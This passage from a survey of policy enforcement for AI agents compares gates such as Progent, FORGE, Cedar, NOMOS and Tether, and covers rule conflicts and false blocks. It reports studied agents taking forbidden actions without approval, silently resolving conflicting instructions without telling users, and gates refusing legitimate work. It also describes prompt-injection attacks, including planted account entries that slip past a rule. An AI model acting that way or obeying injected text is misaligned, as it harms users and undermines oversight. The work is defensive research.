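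The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks on both. In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results show how well the model wrote policies but reveal little about how much protection the approval step adds. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed, and none did when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so few updates would have needed review.

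Most failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text might lead the update step to loosen those policies. The solver can detect the loosening, but the person or program that approves it still has to recognize that the reason given for it is false.

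### FORGE: rules about what influenced what

An email containing a customer's address may be fine or may be a leak, depending on why the agent is sending it. Progent's rules can check the recipient and the text but not where they came from. FORGE, the gate presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with arrows from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. Its policies are in Datalog, a rule language that came out of database research. The shop could write:

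```
FromOutside(e) :- OutsideEmail(e).
FromOutside(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromOutside(d).
Private(e)     :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e)     :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)        :- SendEmail(a), ToStranger(a),
                  FromOutside(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose a stranger emails the shop, and the agent summarizes the email, looks up a customer's record, and then tries to reply to the stranger. The first line labels the email as coming from outside. The second line passes that label to the summary, and then to the attempted reply. The next two lines do the same for private data, so the last line blocks the reply.

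These rules chain, but they only add labels. A label that one rule can add stays justified whatever the other rules do, so firing order doesn't affect the result. The process must also end, because 40 events and two kinds of label allow at most 80 additions. The engine works out all the approvals before it tests a condition such as "there is no approval". FORGE can therefore reason over many steps without the loops and order effects of the shop's production rules.

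The graph tends to overstate influence. It treats whatever the model writes as dependent on the whole conversation it was given, so after one outside email, all of the agent's later actions carry the outside label. Without the `ToStranger` condition, the shop's agent could not answer a customer who had emailed about their own order.

A comparison on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, shows how large this drawback can be. In all four versions, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

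| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy refuses any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The finer policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, and it saves almost twice as many tasks. With the simple list of tools, the agent completed 11 more tasks per hundred than under the finer policy when there was no attack, but the list let through about two more attacks per hundred. A company that handles large payments might accept the finer policy's loss of usefulness, but many others would not. These figures aren't directly comparable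 with Progent's, because the unprotected agent in Progent's tests fell for more attacks.

FORGE did better where the policy was a company's own rules. On τ²-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it raised the average completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline version and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which the gate blocked something. The airline results ranged from a 14.5-point gain for GPT-5.2 to a 1.5-point loss for Gemini. The small effect in retail fits what Reddy and colleagues found with their simpler gates.

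Another test used a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Without FORGE, they queried a government database 40 times in 15 runs without the required approval. With FORGE, they made no such queries, because after each refusal they asked for approval and tried again. They answered every question correctly in both versions, but the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59. The gate's median decision time on τ²-bench was below one millisecond, so much of the delay came from the extra steps after refusals.

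Datalog has no built-in support for time, so to limit the agent to five refunds an hour, the shop would have to handle the timestamps itself. Datalog facts are also either true or false. If the policy relies on an AI classifier that gives an email a 60% probability of being fraudulent, the policy's author has to choose a cut-off that turns that probability into a yes or a no.

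## Conflicting rules

The order of FORGE's Datalog rules doesn't affect their result, but a shop can write conflicting rules in any rule language. When two rules conflict over a refund, the outcome depends on a priority order set in advance, a person's decision or, if the rules are in a prompt, the model's output.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two rules contradict each other directly when one requires what the other forbids, as with the faulty $900 laptop that came back on Saturday evening. Rule 4 requires a refund by Sunday evening, and Rule 2 forbids one before the manager is back on Monday. The contradiction depends on the circumstances, because the agent could have followed both rules if the laptop had come back on a Tuesday.

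A redundant rule adds nothing to the others. Suppose an employee writes that refunds above $800 need a manager, not knowing that Rule 2 already covers them. The extra rule does no harm until the owner raises Rule 2's limit to $1,000. A $900 refund then still needs a manager because of the employee's rule, which the owner may never have seen.

One rule can also keep another from ever applying. This can happen when a program reads a list of rules from the top and stops at the first match. If "refer refunds above $500 to a manager" comes before "refer refunds above $800 to the owner", the program sends every refund above $800 to a manager instead of the owner.

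Two rules can also create a deadlock, where each action must wait for the other. Say the warehouse accepts a return only if the refund is already on record, and the refund function pays only if the warehouse has accepted the return. Each rule guards against a real mistake, but together they block every refund. A single rule can also create a deadlock, like the one that blocked the login tools until the user had logged in.

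### Why reading the rules is not enough

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The shop's four rules form six pairs, which the owner can easily check. But 200 rules form 19,900 pairs, and checking them at a minute each would take more than 330 hours.

Even then, the reader would miss conflicts that arise only when three rules combine. The laptop case is one of these, because it also involves the staff rota, which gives managers the weekend off. Without the rota, a manager could approve the refund on Sunday. Without Rule 2, the agent could pay at once, and without Rule 4, the customer could wait until Monday. There are 1,313,400 groups of three among 200 rules, and the rota is probably in a different document from the refund policy.

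### Five ways to pick a winner

Suppose the customer with the laptop belongs to the loyalty club, and another rule gives members immediate store credit for faulty goods. Three rules now apply to the return. Rule 2 comes first in the list. Rule 4 is the newest, and the owner has given it the highest priority number. The store-credit rule has the most conditions, since it requires both a fault and membership.

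| Method | Rule that wins | What happens on Saturday | What the method hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric priority | Rule 4 | The shop pays $900 to the card without approval | The reason for the ranking |
| Most specific first | Store credit | The customer gets $900 in credit | Whether the narrower rule matters more |
| Most recent first | Rule 4 | The shop pays $900 to the card without approval | Whether the older rule still covers this order |
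| First match | Rule 2 | The customer waits until Monday | Every matching rule further down |
| Deny overrides permit | Rule 2 | The customer waits until Monday | The missed deadline |

Priority numbers are easy to understand with three rules. With 200, anyone adding a rule has to choose a number that is right relative to all the others, and the number doesn't record why it was chosen. Specificity depends on how someone wrote the rule. If the owner adds the conditions "the customer has an account" and "the order is paid" to Rule 4, it now has three conditions and overrides the store-credit rule, although it covers almost the same cases as before.

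"Most recent" can mean the newest rule, as in the table, but in many rule engines it means the rule that matches the newest facts. Which rule wins may then depend on whether the fault report or the customer's confirmation arrived last. Preferring the newest rule can also be wrong. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an incident from before it expired. Two rules that seem to conflict may apply to different dates, products or regions, so the agent has to find out which one covers the case.

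Letting a refusal win is usually the safest choice for refunds, but it still breaks Rule 4 without alerting the owner. All five methods always produce an answer, so the program never reports that the rules disagreed. The shop could instead treat such a disagreement as an error and refer it to a person, who in this case might phone a manager at home.

### Errors in company firewalls

A firewall filters network traffic, and many firewalls apply the first matching rule in a list. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, measured how well companies write these lists. His paper *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010) describes a study published in 2004 that checked 37 rule sets for 12 kinds of error. The companies' firewalls often enforced rules that violated well-established security guidelines.

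A follow-up to the 2004 study used more than 80 rule sets for Check Point and Cisco firewalls, according to Wool's *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009) reported that the follow-up confirmed the earlier study's main findings. In the larger sample, newer firewall software did not come with fewer errors, although the 2004 study had suggested that it did. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), a thesis on network configuration, quotes Wool's conclusion "that there are no good high-complexity rule sets".

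Wool counted risky settings, so these studies don't show how often two rules contradict each other. The 37 rule sets came from organizations that had paid for an audit, and Wool acknowledged that they might be worse than average. A complex rule set also has more places for a mistake, even when no rules conflict. Still, the results are a good reason to keep rule sets small, and they show that professional administrators made such mistakes in systems protecting their own companies.

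### Asking a solver

A solver can check all amounts and all combinations of facts at once. A programmer first translates each rule's condition into logic. Suppose the gate permits a refund if

faulty ∧ confirmed

and forbids it if

amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved.

To find out whether the two rules can disagree, the programmer asks whether both conditions can be true together:

faulty ∧ confirmed ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved.

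The solver finds that the rules can overlap and returns an example, such as a confirmed $501 refund for a faulty item with no approval. The owner must then decide whether the overlap is a mistake. Here it is intended, because Rule 2 is meant to hold back some refunds that would otherwise go ahead. If the solver finds that no such case exists, that proves the rules don't overlap for any possible amount, which no number of test refunds could prove.

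Redundancy is a similar question. The employee's rule about refunds above $800 is redundant if nothing satisfies

(amount > 800 ∧ ¬approved) ∧ ¬(amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved).

Any amount above 800 is also above 500, so the solver finds no case, and the shop can delete the rule.

For the laptop, the solver has to look for a time when the shop could pay. Count the hours from 6 p.m. on Saturday, when the customer returned it, and let *p* be the time of the approval and *r* the time of the refund. Rule 4 requires *r* ≤ 24, and Rule 2 requires *p* ≤ *r*. The manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, so *p* ≥ 39. Together these give

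39 ≤ *p* ≤ *r* ≤ 24,

which is impossible. Many solvers can also list the conditions that cause the impossibility, so the owner would see that the rota is one of them. To find every return time with this problem, the solver would have to search for times at which no refund time works, which is a harder kind of question. And if nobody has translated the rota into logic, the solver will report that Rules 2 and 4 are consistent.

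FORGE checks for contradictory and redundant Datalog rules. But as Yu and colleagues point out, its designers don't report how often these checks find a problem, so it is hard to tell how much they help.

### What Cedar's fixed order settles

Cedar, the policy language in AWS's refund tutorial, always lets a refusal win. A rule can name who is making a request, the action and the thing acted on. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a schema also lists the types, attributes and actions that the rules may mention, and a validator checks the rules against it. The two rules above could look like this:

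```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.faulty && context.confirmed };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.manager_approved };
```

Both rules match the $900 laptop, so Cedar refuses the refund. It would do the same if the rules were in the opposite order. Nobody has to assign priority numbers, and no rule can keep another from applying just by being listed first.

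A permit can be useless, however. Suppose the owner adds a permit that lets regular customers get refunds of up to $700 without a manager. The `forbid` rule still blocks everything above $500, so the new permit has no effect on the refunds it was meant for. The owner needs to put the exception in the `unless` part of the `forbid` rule instead.

Cedar's order of precedence also can't resolve a deadlock between two prohibitions, since both are refusals. A gate can't enforce a duty such as Rule 4, so Cedar finds no contradiction in the laptop case, and the customer still waits until Monday.

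In FORGE (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*), as in Cedar, a rule that refuses a call overrides one that allows it. Cedar also refuses any call that no rule covers, while FORGE lets whoever deploys the gate choose that default.

### A medical policy in Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the written policy. Cedar's own tools, which are ordinary software, then checked for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, conflicting rules and rules that could never have any effect. If they found a problem, the model received the error message and tried again, up to three times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the rules matched the meaning of the original text.

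The test used an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had created it with an AI model's help and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents through their Cedar rules. In 300 runs on ordinary tasks with the handwritten safeguards in place, no agent broke any of those 23 rules, yet the Cedar rules blocked something in 167 of the runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to their rules covering more of the policy.

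The details are less encouraging, because Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. These were ordinary tasks, not attacks, and a gate that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. Some of the refusals may have been correct, since the policy requires the user to confirm each change. But the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered and didn't test whether agents could still complete their tasks.

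Two rules fired most often across all the recordings, 416 times each. One required the agent to restate the patient's identity, and the other required it to get the user's confirmation. The equal counts suggest that both rules blocked the same calls and that one may be redundant.

The rule set begins by permitting everything and then adds prohibitions. Every prohibition deliberately overlaps with that first permit, so the owner would learn nothing from a list of these overlaps. The design also gives up Cedar's default refusal, so an agent can use a new tool until someone writes a rule against it.

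Cedar keeps no history either. Separate code works out facts such as "the user has confirmed" and passes them to Cedar with each request. Checking the Cedar rules alone would therefore miss a conflict that only appears over several calls, like the one between the warehouse and the refund function.

### Contradictions in agents' instructions

Developers often give coding agents instructions in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the software adds to the prompt. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". A developer can have personal rules as well as the project's rules, and neither set overrides the other. Anthropic recommends blocking an action reliably with a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call.

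The companies that build agents also write contradictory instructions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided Claude Code's 1,490-line system prompt into 56 blocks. Checking every combination for five kinds of problem would have taken about 15,680 comparisons, but comparing only blocks on related subjects reduced this to between 100 and 200. Mason found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool, which the prompt told the agent to use "ALWAYS" in general and "NEVER" while saving or submitting code. Another 13 were repetitions with slightly different wording, which agree now but could diverge if someone edits only one copy.

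According to Mason, simple software could have found 20 of the 21 problems without an AI model. The exception resembles the warehouse deadlock. In planning mode, the prompt restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids editing files from the command line, so the agent may have no permitted way to make an edit. Mason labelled the problems by hand in one version of the prompt, from February 2026, and did not measure whether they made the agent behave badly.

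Outright contradictions seem less common in ordinary projects. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, used a model to search the instruction files of 100 popular projects. It flagged 28 files for conflicts, and one of the researchers confirmed 16. One project told agents to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`. Nobody checked the other 72 files by hand, so the real number may be higher. As with Wool's firewalls, more rules came with more errors. About 81% of the files with confirmed conflicts had 200 lines or more, compared with 42% of all files.

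Many projects keep separate instruction files for different agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found different guidance in 16.1% of them, though some of the differences may be intentional. In one project, AGENTS.md tells agents to check the formatting of JavaScript code with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome. By default, Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md if the project has a CLAUDE.md, so it would see only the instruction about Biome. Agents that read AGENTS.md would use Prettier, and the conflict would show up in the code the agents produce rather than in any one agent's prompt.

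### How models choose between instructions

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested which of several conflicting instructions a model obeys. Claude Opus 5 wrote the 1,080 scenarios, and the team reviewed them. The instructions in each scenario conflicted, for example by demanding different ways to capitalize the same name, so every reply had to break at least one. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared. They ran 14 open models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected almost 1.9 million replies. The table gives the range across models in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions.

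| Model family | Earlier instruction wins, same message | Earlier instruction wins, separate messages | Operator's policy, placed first, beats a later instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

Within one message, the models behaved roughly like a first-match list. Across separate messages, Qwen 3 models were closer to "most recent first". Nobody had declared either order, and a developer could reverse the result by moving a rule from one message to another without rewording it. The last column shows results for a policy in the system message, where developers normally put the most important rules. Only the gpt-oss models usually followed that policy over a later instruction, which fits their training to rank system and developer messages above the user's. Most of the instructions were short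 and had little at stake, such as a rule about capital letters, so a model might take a $500 limit more seriously.

The owner could add priority numbers to the prompt. Laddha and colleagues tested this too, and step-by-step reasoning helped most Qwen models follow the numbers. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, obeyed them in 98.5% of the replies that followed only one of the two instructions. Counting replies that followed neither as failures lowers the figure to 87.1%. No model reliably kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

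Larger commercial models have also struggled when there are many levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, although it had scored above 99% on tests with two levels.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open models and found that a declared order can have unintended effects. In each of 52 scenarios, a preference the agent had saved from earlier conversations conflicted with a company's procedure. Some preferences forbade an action the procedure required, such as changing a database without the user's approval. With no declared order, GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28% of runs with such a preference, and Llama-3.3-70B in 97%.

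Pandey then added a sentence giving the company's procedures absolute precedence. The sentence didn't mention permissions or safety, but the rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 28% to 90%. The model also stopped to ask the user less often, in 11 runs instead of 31 across all kinds of conflict. If the shop's owner added a similar sentence to settle which email template the agent uses, it could also lead the agent to send money to an old card without asking, even though the customer had asked it to check first. Pandey wrote all the scenarios alone and tested fairly small models, but the jump is too large to be due to chance.

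Users would rarely have known about these conflicts. In 89% of Pandey's runs, the agent said nothing about the conflict. When it acted by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of replies to a pair of conflicting instructions mentioned or hinted at the conflict, though they searched only for fixed phrases and may have missed some of these replies.

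Models can often recognize a conflict when asked. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles, such as a buyer's adviser and a seller's. When they asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of answers. When they gave the models an ordinary task, half the answers didn't mention the conflict, and 45% simply followed one role. Asking directly prompts models to look for a problem, so 96% probably overstates how well they would find conflicts in a long prompt. But *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models, especially commercial ones, were good at detecting conflicting instructions.

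Mason argues that an agent can't be trusted to detect the conflicts it resolves while working. Results from Lee, Kum and colleagues support this for an agent in the middle of a task, but also suggest that a model could be useful for reviewing rules beforehand. Claude Code has a command that checks a project's instruction files and reports outdated or conflicting lines. A person still needs to read the report, because 12 of the 28 files that a model flagged for dos Santos and colleagues turned out to have no conflict.

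## Rules that block the wrong things

A rule that conflicts with no other rule can still give the wrong answer in a case its author didn't foresee. Suppose a programmer turns the shop's Rule 3, that the customer must confirm before any refund, into a gate that checks for the word "yes" in the customer's last message. If a customer writes "sure, go ahead", the gate blocks a refund the customer has confirmed (a false block). If another writes "yes, I saw your email, but I'd rather have a replacement", the gate allows a refund the customer hasn't confirmed (a missed violation).

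Both errors occur because the rule's wording doesn't match its purpose. The owner wants to prevent refunds that people didn't agree to, but the gate only tests for three letters. Adding "OK" to the list would remove some false blocks but also let through "OK, but what happens if I say no?". Making such a rule stricter or looser mostly reduces one error by increasing the other.

A better rule tests something closer to its purpose. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with outdated data, the bluntest rule refused a write after any change to the database. Under that rule, only 29.0% of attempts ended safely and successfully, although many of the others were attempts that any good rule should refuse. The version check raised the figure to 38.1%, and the condition check to 74.4%. But when the researchers deleted the permission condition in a simulation, about 8% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

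### When most refusals are mistakes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. The gate blocks 95% of the harmful calls and 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9.5 | 29.7 | 39.2 |
| Allowed | 0.5 | 960.3 | 960.8 |
| All calls | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The gate refuses about 39 calls, and about 30 of those refusals are mistakes. If *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful calls that the gate catches and *f* the share of harmless calls that it blocks, the mistaken share of refusals is

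*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

In this example, 76% of refusals are mistakes. If only one call in 1,000 is harmful, the share rises to 97%. Catching every harmful call would barely change the 76%, but cutting *f*, the share of harmless calls refused, from 3% to 1% would lower it to 51%. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, expect most refusals of real agents to be mistakes because real attacks are rare.

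The gate makes about three false blocks for each harmful call it stops, so it is still worth having if a harmful call does more than about three times as much damage as a false block. A wrong $900 refund probably does, if a false block takes five minutes of a clerk's time. The gate becomes less useful if people start to dismiss its warnings because most of them are wrong.

### A drug alert that doctors obeyed

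Doctors often override the warnings that hospital ordering software gives about dangerous drug combinations. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a near-absolute block would work better. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a strict rule.

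The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. For one group, the software blocked an order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. For the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as usual. Between August 2006 and February 2007, the clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 set off an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%).

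The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late, though none came to harm. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

The trial mainly measured how often doctors obeyed the alert. A doctor who gave up a drug the patient urgently needed would count as a success, so the 57.2% doesn't show how many of the changed decisions were right. The four delays amount to about 2% of the alerts in that group, and there may have been others that nobody identified. The hospitals later had a pharmacist call the doctor about such orders instead. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason, such as treatment for HIV.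 A shop would repeat the mistake in the trial's design if it judged its gate by the number of refunds refused without finding out what happened to the customers.

### Older ways to allow exceptions

In 1985, Alexander Borgida of Rutgers University proposed a middle option between refusing a write and abandoning the rule it breaks. He suggested treating constraints as descriptions of the normal case. When a write breaks one, the system raises an exception, and an authorized person can allow the data to stay. The database records that the data is exceptional, and the constraint still applies to everything else.

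Suppose a faulty heater has scorched a customer's carpet, and the owner wants to refund $50 more than the customer paid for the heater. Rule 1 forbids this. With Borgida's method, a manager can exempt this order from the rule, which still applies to all others. A sales report that assumes refunds never exceed payments can also detect the exempted order and handle it separately.

Robert Balzer, at the University of Southern California, went further in 1991 and proposed tolerating inconsistency. The database accepts data that breaks a constraint, marks it, and leaves the repair for later. It hides the marked rows from programs that can't handle inconsistent data. This way, the shop could accept a complaint with a mistyped order number. An employee could start looking for the right order at once, while the complaint stayed hidden from the refund function until someone corrected it.

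Hospitals have a similar arrangement for patient records, often called "break the glass". In an emergency, a doctor can open a normally restricted record by giving a reason, and the system logs the access for someone to review afterwards. This means the people who write the access rules don't have to predict every emergency.

Tolerating errors works well when someone can repair them. A mistyped order number is easy to correct, but a mistaken refund may be impossible to recover. Reviewing actions afterward also works partly because doctors know they will have to answer for what they did. An agent that could override its own gate would have no such reason to hold back, and the money would be gone before anyone read the log. The shop's agent should therefore be able to request an override but not issue one.

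### Rules that a model extracts from a policy

When an AI model turns a written policy into rules, the rules can miss the policy's purpose in new ways. Yu and colleagues, whose gate sharply reduced violations on τ²-bench, also counted the defects in the rules their model produced.

Each rule in NOMOS has a name, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until the condition is true. When the fact a rule checks is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a forbidden rule lets it through. For example, if a refund requires confirmation and the gate has no record of it, the precondition blocks the refund.

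The model reads each policy sentence and chooses from a list of conditions that a person has prepared, such as "the user has confirmed", without writing any code. It does this five times. Ordinary software compares every proposed rule with the tool definitions, and the compiler then keeps only rules that appear in most of the attempts.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Users must log in before they can use the login tools | 0 | 4 |
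| The rule demands confirmation for reading | The customer must approve a look at a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs a value that the tool doesn't take | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | A login rule where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | "Block every tool when…" | 11 | 2 |
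| Total | | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The software repaired some of these rules and rejected others. After it merged the duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate extraction with all the checks off, in which 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checks. But the software checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each look fine.

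### A rule that was exactly backwards

A rule can pass every structural check and still enforce the opposite of the policy. In a development test, a telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught this when they tested the rule against their recordings. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it made sense and refused none of 44 calls. The right fix was to remove the rule from payment requests and keep it for restoring lines.

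The method flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so it finds only gross errors. No airline rule reached that threshold, although one refused 31 of 43 flight changes. Most such refusals happened because the gate accepts each confirmation only once, and the agent often made two changes after a single "yes". Whether these refusals were wrong depends on how one reads the policy.

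In one run with the gate, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend the gate's behavior because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. A gate could avoid this false block by comparing the new booking with the approved one.

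Another false block came from a policy sentence that seems clear, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The rule based on it blocked all changes made with the flight tool, including cabin upgrades that kept the same flights, which another part of the policy allows. At least four refusals in the sample were wrong for this reason. The handwritten rules used to measure violations contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed it.

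### What the gate cost

In the airline tests, the gate refused 226 attempted changes, and the number of changes that went ahead fell from 353 to 116. The share of runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, so the gate did more than reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing its job. In retail the share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but almost all of that gain disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 involved two policy requirements that the model had never turned into rules, one of which limits where a refund may go.

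The cost was much higher in some of the AgentDojo settings, where attackers hide instructions in the material that the agent reads.

| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
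| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Those two come mainly from rules that let the agent send things only to people and places the user named. If the user asks the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted, it has to open a link the user never mentioned. The rule blocks that link for the same reason it blocks one planted by an attacker. Even in banking, the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

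One rule in an earlier set of Slack rules checked for a "recipient" value in tools that have no such value, so it never blocked them. With this defect, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases, and the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks. Repairing the rule stopped all the attacks but cut completed tasks to 14.3%. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, partly with the attacks in mind. The AgentDojo attack figures are therefore weaker evidence than those from τ²-bench, which comes with its own policies.

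### When nobody can give approval

General rules that a company could reuse for many agents can also flag harmless runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five such rules on recordings from AgentDojo. Each rule requires prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

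This happened mostly because an AgentDojo user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve anything. A rule that payments need approval therefore blocks all payments. In the recordings of τ-bench, where customers talk to the agent throughout, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before a change, so the same rule would make far more sense there.

The rules also depended on matching words. The monitor searched for signs of approval such as "ack", short for "acknowledge", and matched unrelated Slack tools because their names contain those letters. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered alarms on harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

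A more specific rule, which fired only if the person being paid had never appeared in the account's earlier data, was better at telling payments apart. In banking, it cut alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker could plant a line of text that looked like an account entry, which got past the rule in 94% of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the rule was as accurate as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get through.

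### Commands that hide what they do

A refund tool has one job, so a gate can check much of what a call will do from the tool's name and the values passed to it. But many agents run commands in a terminal, where one line can start a program that does almost anything. A rule that blocks the delete command, `rm`, won't stop a Python script that deletes files. If the rule matches the letters "rm" anywhere in a command, it will also block a harmless search for them in a manual.

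Even an exact reading of the command isn't enough. Suppose the shop's agent does three things:

1. It uploads `report.txt` to an outside website.
2. It copies the customer list into `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` to the same website.

The first and last commands are identical, but the last one leaks the customer list. A rule that checks only the command has to allow both or refuse both.

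Tether, built mainly at Google DeepMind, examines what a command does. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, records the program's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing messages. It then translates this record into simpler actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether applies the command's changes. Otherwise it discards them, much as a database rolls back a transaction. When the agent copies the customer list to `report.txt`, the new file also gets the "sensitive" label, so Tether refuses the second upload.

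Sistla and colleagues replayed 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs from two sets of programming and administration tasks. They compared Tether with auto mode, a checker in Claude Code that uses an AI model to judge commands.

| Checker | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

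Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes allowed connections that the written policy prohibited. But the comparison favors Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can track, which leaves out background programs and database queries. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

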